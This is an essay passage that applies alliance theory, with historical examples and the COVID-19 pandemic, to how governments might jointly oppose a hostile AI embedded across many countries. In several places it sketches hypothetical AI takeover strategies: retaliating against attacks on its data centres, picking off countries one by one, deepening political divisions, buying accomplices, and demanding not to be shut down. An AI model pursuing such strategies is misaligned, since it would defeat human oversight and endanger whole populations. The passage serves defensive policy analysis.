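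Christensen and Snyder attribute the change to how quickly the Russians thought France might fall. When several great powers face a common threat and think attackers have the advantage, each fears that an ally will collapse before help arrives, so they commit themselves early and unconditionally. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging, because a reckless ally can then drag the others into a war. When governments think defenders have the advantage, they expect others to hold out alone, so they pass the buck by leaving the fighting to them. Europe's leaders expected quick victories in 1914, but the war settled into the trenches. They expected trench warfare again in 1939, and the Blitzkrieg proved them wrong.

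The theory explains the contrast between the two wars well, but Christensen and Snyder test it only on those wars. Another problem is that leaders' stated beliefs were sometimes excuses. The French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians in 1938 that attacking Germany's fortifications would be slow and bloody, but he told the British that a joint attack would surely succeed.

If the theory carries over to an AI, equally exposed governments would act together only if they also believed that the AI could overwhelm a country quickly and that nobody else was likely to stop it without their help. A government might wait if it thought its engineers could contain the AI for years, or if it expected the United States, which has most of the world's AI hardware, to deal with the problem.

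Chain-ganging would also be a danger. If one government rashly tried to destroy the AI's data centres without consulting anyone, the AI could retaliate in any country where it was running, which might drag in countries that had no alliance with that government.

### If every country is exposed at once

An alliance normally works by moving strength from safe places to dangerous ones. Suppose a hostile army with a strength of 100 threatens a country with a strength of 40. Two distant allies have 40 each, and each loses 10 on the way. If both send everything, the defenders have 40 + 30 + 30 = 100, enough to match the army. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier three-country illustration.

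If the army is replaced by an AI that is present in all three countries, none of them can safely send its cyber specialists or spare generators abroad, because it may need them at home. The alliance may still be useful for sharing information, but much of its strength can't be moved between members.

This is fatal only if the AI can be strong in several places at once. If it has a fixed amount of computing power, it must divide its effort. Attacking all three countries equally would leave it with about 33 in each, less than each country's 40. If it concentrated on one country, the other two could send help. But if copies of the AI can act at full strength everywhere, it has 100 in each country against 40, and the alliance fails. The supply of chips matters a great deal because it limits how many fronts the AI can fight on.

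An AI might also attack only some countries. Christensen and Snyder argue that Hitler could attack isolated victims one by one because his opponents kept passing the buck. An AI could likewise disrupt one country and assure the rest that they had nothing to fear. An AI present everywhere could reach any country, but some governments could still hope to be spared, or at least to be attacked last. *Bandwagoning for Profit* calls acting on this hope "distancing", and cites Churchill's remark that small states feed a crocodile in the hope that it will eat them last.

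Some distrust between the allies might help. Niou and Zeigler modelled coalitions of rivals facing a common threat and found that rivalry inside a coalition makes its members commit more resources and free-ride less, which improves their chances of winning. Weaker members have to commit a larger share of their resources than stronger ones. By this reasoning, the United States and China might commit more to a coalition against an AI than two countries that trusted each other would. But the result applies to rivals that have already joined forces, and getting them to do so might be the hardest part.

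### Why governments fail to respond

Buck-passing is a calculated choice, but governments also fail to oppose threats because they are too divided to act. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller calls this underbalancing and explains it by whether a country's leaders agree about the threat, whether the leadership is united, whether society is united, and how easily the government could fall. He tests the theory on Britain and France between the world wars, France from 1877 to 1913, and the war of the 1860s in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. Fragmented states whose leaders have to worry about politics at home are the most prone to underbalancing. They may miss the danger, ignore it, or respond in what Schweller calls "paltry and imprudent ways".

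An embedded AI could make all four conditions worse. The finance minister might see it as essential while the defence minister saw it as an enemy. Companies that depended on it would lobby to keep it, and voters might punish a government that removed a service they used every day. An invading army usually unites at least part of a country against it, whereas an AI that treats people's illnesses would have sincere defenders. If it advised several factions, it could also deliberately deepen these divisions.

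Governments would also struggle to know how much opposition was enough. Beckerman (2022), in *Is there a cyber security dilemma?*, argues that states can't balance specifically against cyber capabilities, because an attack doesn't reveal everything a rival can do or might intend. Her main example is Shamoon, a computer virus she attributes to Iran, which struck Saudi Arabia's state oil company in 2012. The two countries were bitter rivals, but the attack did not lead to a military clash.

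This suggests that governments would respond less to an AI's hidden abilities than to a visible army. Beckerman makes one exception for cyberattacks aimed at a leader's political survival, which may be unexpectedly provocative. An AI that quietly stole money might therefore provoke less opposition than one that leaked a president's messages, even if the theft did the country more harm.

### When states side with the stronger power

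Walt thinks states usually balance. *Bandwagoning for Profit* summarises his view that they are most likely to do so when they are strong enough to affect the outcome, when allies are available, and when the result of the war is still in doubt. If any of these conditions is missing, bandwagoning becomes somewhat more likely.

Nearness is not on that list, but Walt mentions it elsewhere. In a passage quoted by the Center for World Conflict and Peace's *Alliances, Bandwagoning, and Asia* (2011), he writes that a weak state without support may have little choice but to submit to "a larger and stronger neighbor", and that this is how spheres of influence begin. Nearness can therefore give a state more reason to oppose a power, by making that power more alarming, while also making opposition more dangerous.

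Few countries are weak, isolated and close to a great power all at once. A sufficiently strong AI could put every country in that position. Even the United States might be unable to affect the outcome. Countries would still have allies, but the AI would be inside the allies' systems too, and they might have no help to spare. The AI would also be as near as any neighbour, at least in its ability to do harm. Walt's theory, best known for predicting resistance, would then predict that many governments would give in.

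Weak neighbours don't always behave as the theory predicts. Iran resisted Moscow in 1946, and three years later, according to a note in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, the Shah assured Truman that he would go on resisting whether or not Washington helped. Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, and began to accommodate it only after losing about a tenth of its territory. Governments sometimes keep resisting until they learn that it is hopeless.

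The AI's aims would also matter. According to a set of notes on Walt's book, *Stephen M. Walt. 1987. The Origins of Alliances* (2010), states should balance against an aggressor whose intentions nothing can change. Appeasing a power that will attack anyway achieves little. If governments thought an AI meant to get rid of them all, even very weak ones would have nothing to lose by fighting. They would be more tempted to submit if it seemed to want something limited, such as electricity and a promise not to shut it down.

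An early response would avoid some of these problems. Walt warned in a 1985 article, quoted in the blog summary *Walt* (2008), that states risk their survival if they do not curb a potential hegemon before it becomes too strong. The best time to act against an AI might be when it had done little harm and most people found it useful, which is also when the case for acting would be weakest.

### What a state could gain by joining

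An objection to this is that an AI without land has none to share. Many of the states that have joined an aggressor did so for territory. After Napoleon defeated Russia in 1807, he offered the tsar an alliance and encouraged him to expand into Finland and the Ottoman Empire. Italy attacked France in 1940 partly to gain territory. Without that prospect, a government might have much less reason to help an AI against other countries.

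*Bandwagoning for Profit* gives this objection some support, because Schweller argues that rewards attract partners more effectively than threats do. A state that joins under pressure tends to desert at the first opportunity. An AI that could only threaten might gain many resentful partners and lose them after its first setback.

States can also be rewarded with things other than land for joining a side. In 1670 Louis XIV promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year, as well as territory, for joining a war against the Dutch. States have also joined a side because it looked like the future. Schweller thinks the Soviet satellite Sputnik won over more countries than Soviet military pressure could. An AI could offer money, new medicines or faster economic growth. It could also help one state take land from another without taking any itself.

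The objection is therefore strongest against an AI that has little to offer or that nobody trusts. Trust would be an obstacle. Walt argues that balancing alliances are naturally credible, because each member joins to protect itself, but that a dominant power has to make a sacrifice to convince a weaker partner that it won't be betrayed. Napoleon and Hitler attacked states that had cooperated with them, and this did more than anything else to unite their enemies. An AI could build trust by paying in advance, but a government would still have to wonder what would happen once the AI no longer needed it.

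### The cost of removal

A government that wanted to remove an embedded AI would have to replace whatever the AI was doing, often while people still depended on it. Opposing a neighbour's army is expensive and may lead to deaths, but it doesn't usually require a government to shut down its own hospitals.

Europe faced a milder version of this problem in 2022. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas the year before. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union banned Russian coal and most Russian oil within the year, but not gas, though Russia itself cut off much of the gas supply. European governments saw Russia as a threat and sent weapons to Ukraine, but kept buying the Russian fuel they found hardest to replace.

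The cost of removing the AI also gives each government a reason to leave removal to others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI has a 10% chance of turning hostile and would then do 200 units of damage to a country, for an expected loss of 20. Half of that loss comes from copies running at home and half from copies abroad, and removing the copies at home costs 12. The table shows the total expected cost to one country, so lower is better.

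| | Other countries remove the AI | Other countries keep it |
|---|---|---|
| This country removes it | 12 | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| This country keeps it | 10 | 20 |

This country does better by keeping the AI, whatever the others do. If every government reasons this way, each faces an expected loss of 20, rather than the 12 each would face if all gave it up. So buck-passing doesn't depend on distance, because every country here is equally exposed and each still gains by leaving the others to give it up.

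The example leaves out retaliation, which would make acting alone even less attractive. It also assumes the AI is equally likely to turn hostile no matter who removes it. A binding agreement to remove it together would solve the problem in the table, but governments would need a way to check that nobody had secretly kept a copy.

Preparation could reduce the harm a country would suffer by opposing the AI. After giving way to Hitler at Munich, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain shifted spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack would probably fail. Christensen and Snyder say this let him promise to defend Poland with less fear of immediate casualties. A country with tested backup systems, and staff who could still run its payments without the AI, would similarly have more freedom to oppose it. The country would have to build those backups before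 anyone was sure they were necessary.

### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic is the nearest thing to a test of how governments respond to a danger present in almost every country. At first, governments responded mostly at the national level. By April 2020, more than nine in ten people lived in countries that restricted arrivals from abroad, according to the Pew Research Center. Closing a border made some sense even when the virus was already inside, because each new case could start another outbreak. But many governments closed their borders with little coordination.

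Governments also kept medical supplies for themselves. When Italy asked other European Union members for protective equipment, none responded at first, and France and Germany restricted exports of masks. By late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports because of the pandemic. These governments recognized the threat and feared that sending supplies abroad would leave too few at home.

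Countries cooperated better on COVID-19 when sharing required them to give up less. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and researchers abroad could begin designing vaccines within days. Britain gave its first approved dose that December. Vaccines were scarce, however. COVAX, an international scheme to buy and distribute them, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply directly, and India, a major supplier, halted most exports when its own cases surged.

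Governments facing an AI might behave as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could share a method of detecting hidden copies of the AI as easily as scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence, but they might hoard backup chips, generators and engineers. The pandemic also suggests that a common danger is not enough to produce a common defence. Member states of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

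The comparison fails in several ways, though:

- A virus has no aims. It can't bargain with a government, reward an accomplice or punish a country for making vaccines, so nobody could bandwagon with COVID-19.
- No country needed the virus to run its hospitals. Lockdowns were expensive, but getting rid of the virus would have cost nobody an essential service.
- Distance still helped. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few deaths before most adults were vaccinated. It could not have done this if the virus had already been in every town.

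The pandemic was easier to respond to than a hostile AI would be, because governments had more time and no reason to side with the virus. They had some success against it, but a vaccine took about a year, and they might not have that long against a capable AI.

### Signs of a common response in 2026

Some governments have begun to describe AI itself as a shared problem. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI may be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

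Nine days earlier, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva had agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). That agreement mostly concerns how states may use AI against each other, whereas Burnham's proposal also covers what AI might do without a state directing it.

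Neither counts as balancing in Walt's sense, which requires a particular threat to oppose. The British proposal names no AI as an adversary, and so far it is a plan for an agreement, with no signatories or pooled resources. It would mainly require governments to supervise their own companies, which makes it more like arms control than a military alliance. Its supporters can also believe AI will do a great deal of good.

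Calling this underbalancing would be unfair, because the AI that governments would have to balance against does not exist yet. The proposal could still make later opposition easier. If countries disclosed incidents to each other, they would have some information about an AI's abilities, the kind of information Beckerman thinks states lack about their rivals' cyber forces. More concrete signs of balancing would include joint exercises in running a power grid without AI, chip reserves that allies had agreed to share, or a commitment to shut down a dangerous system in every member country at the same time.
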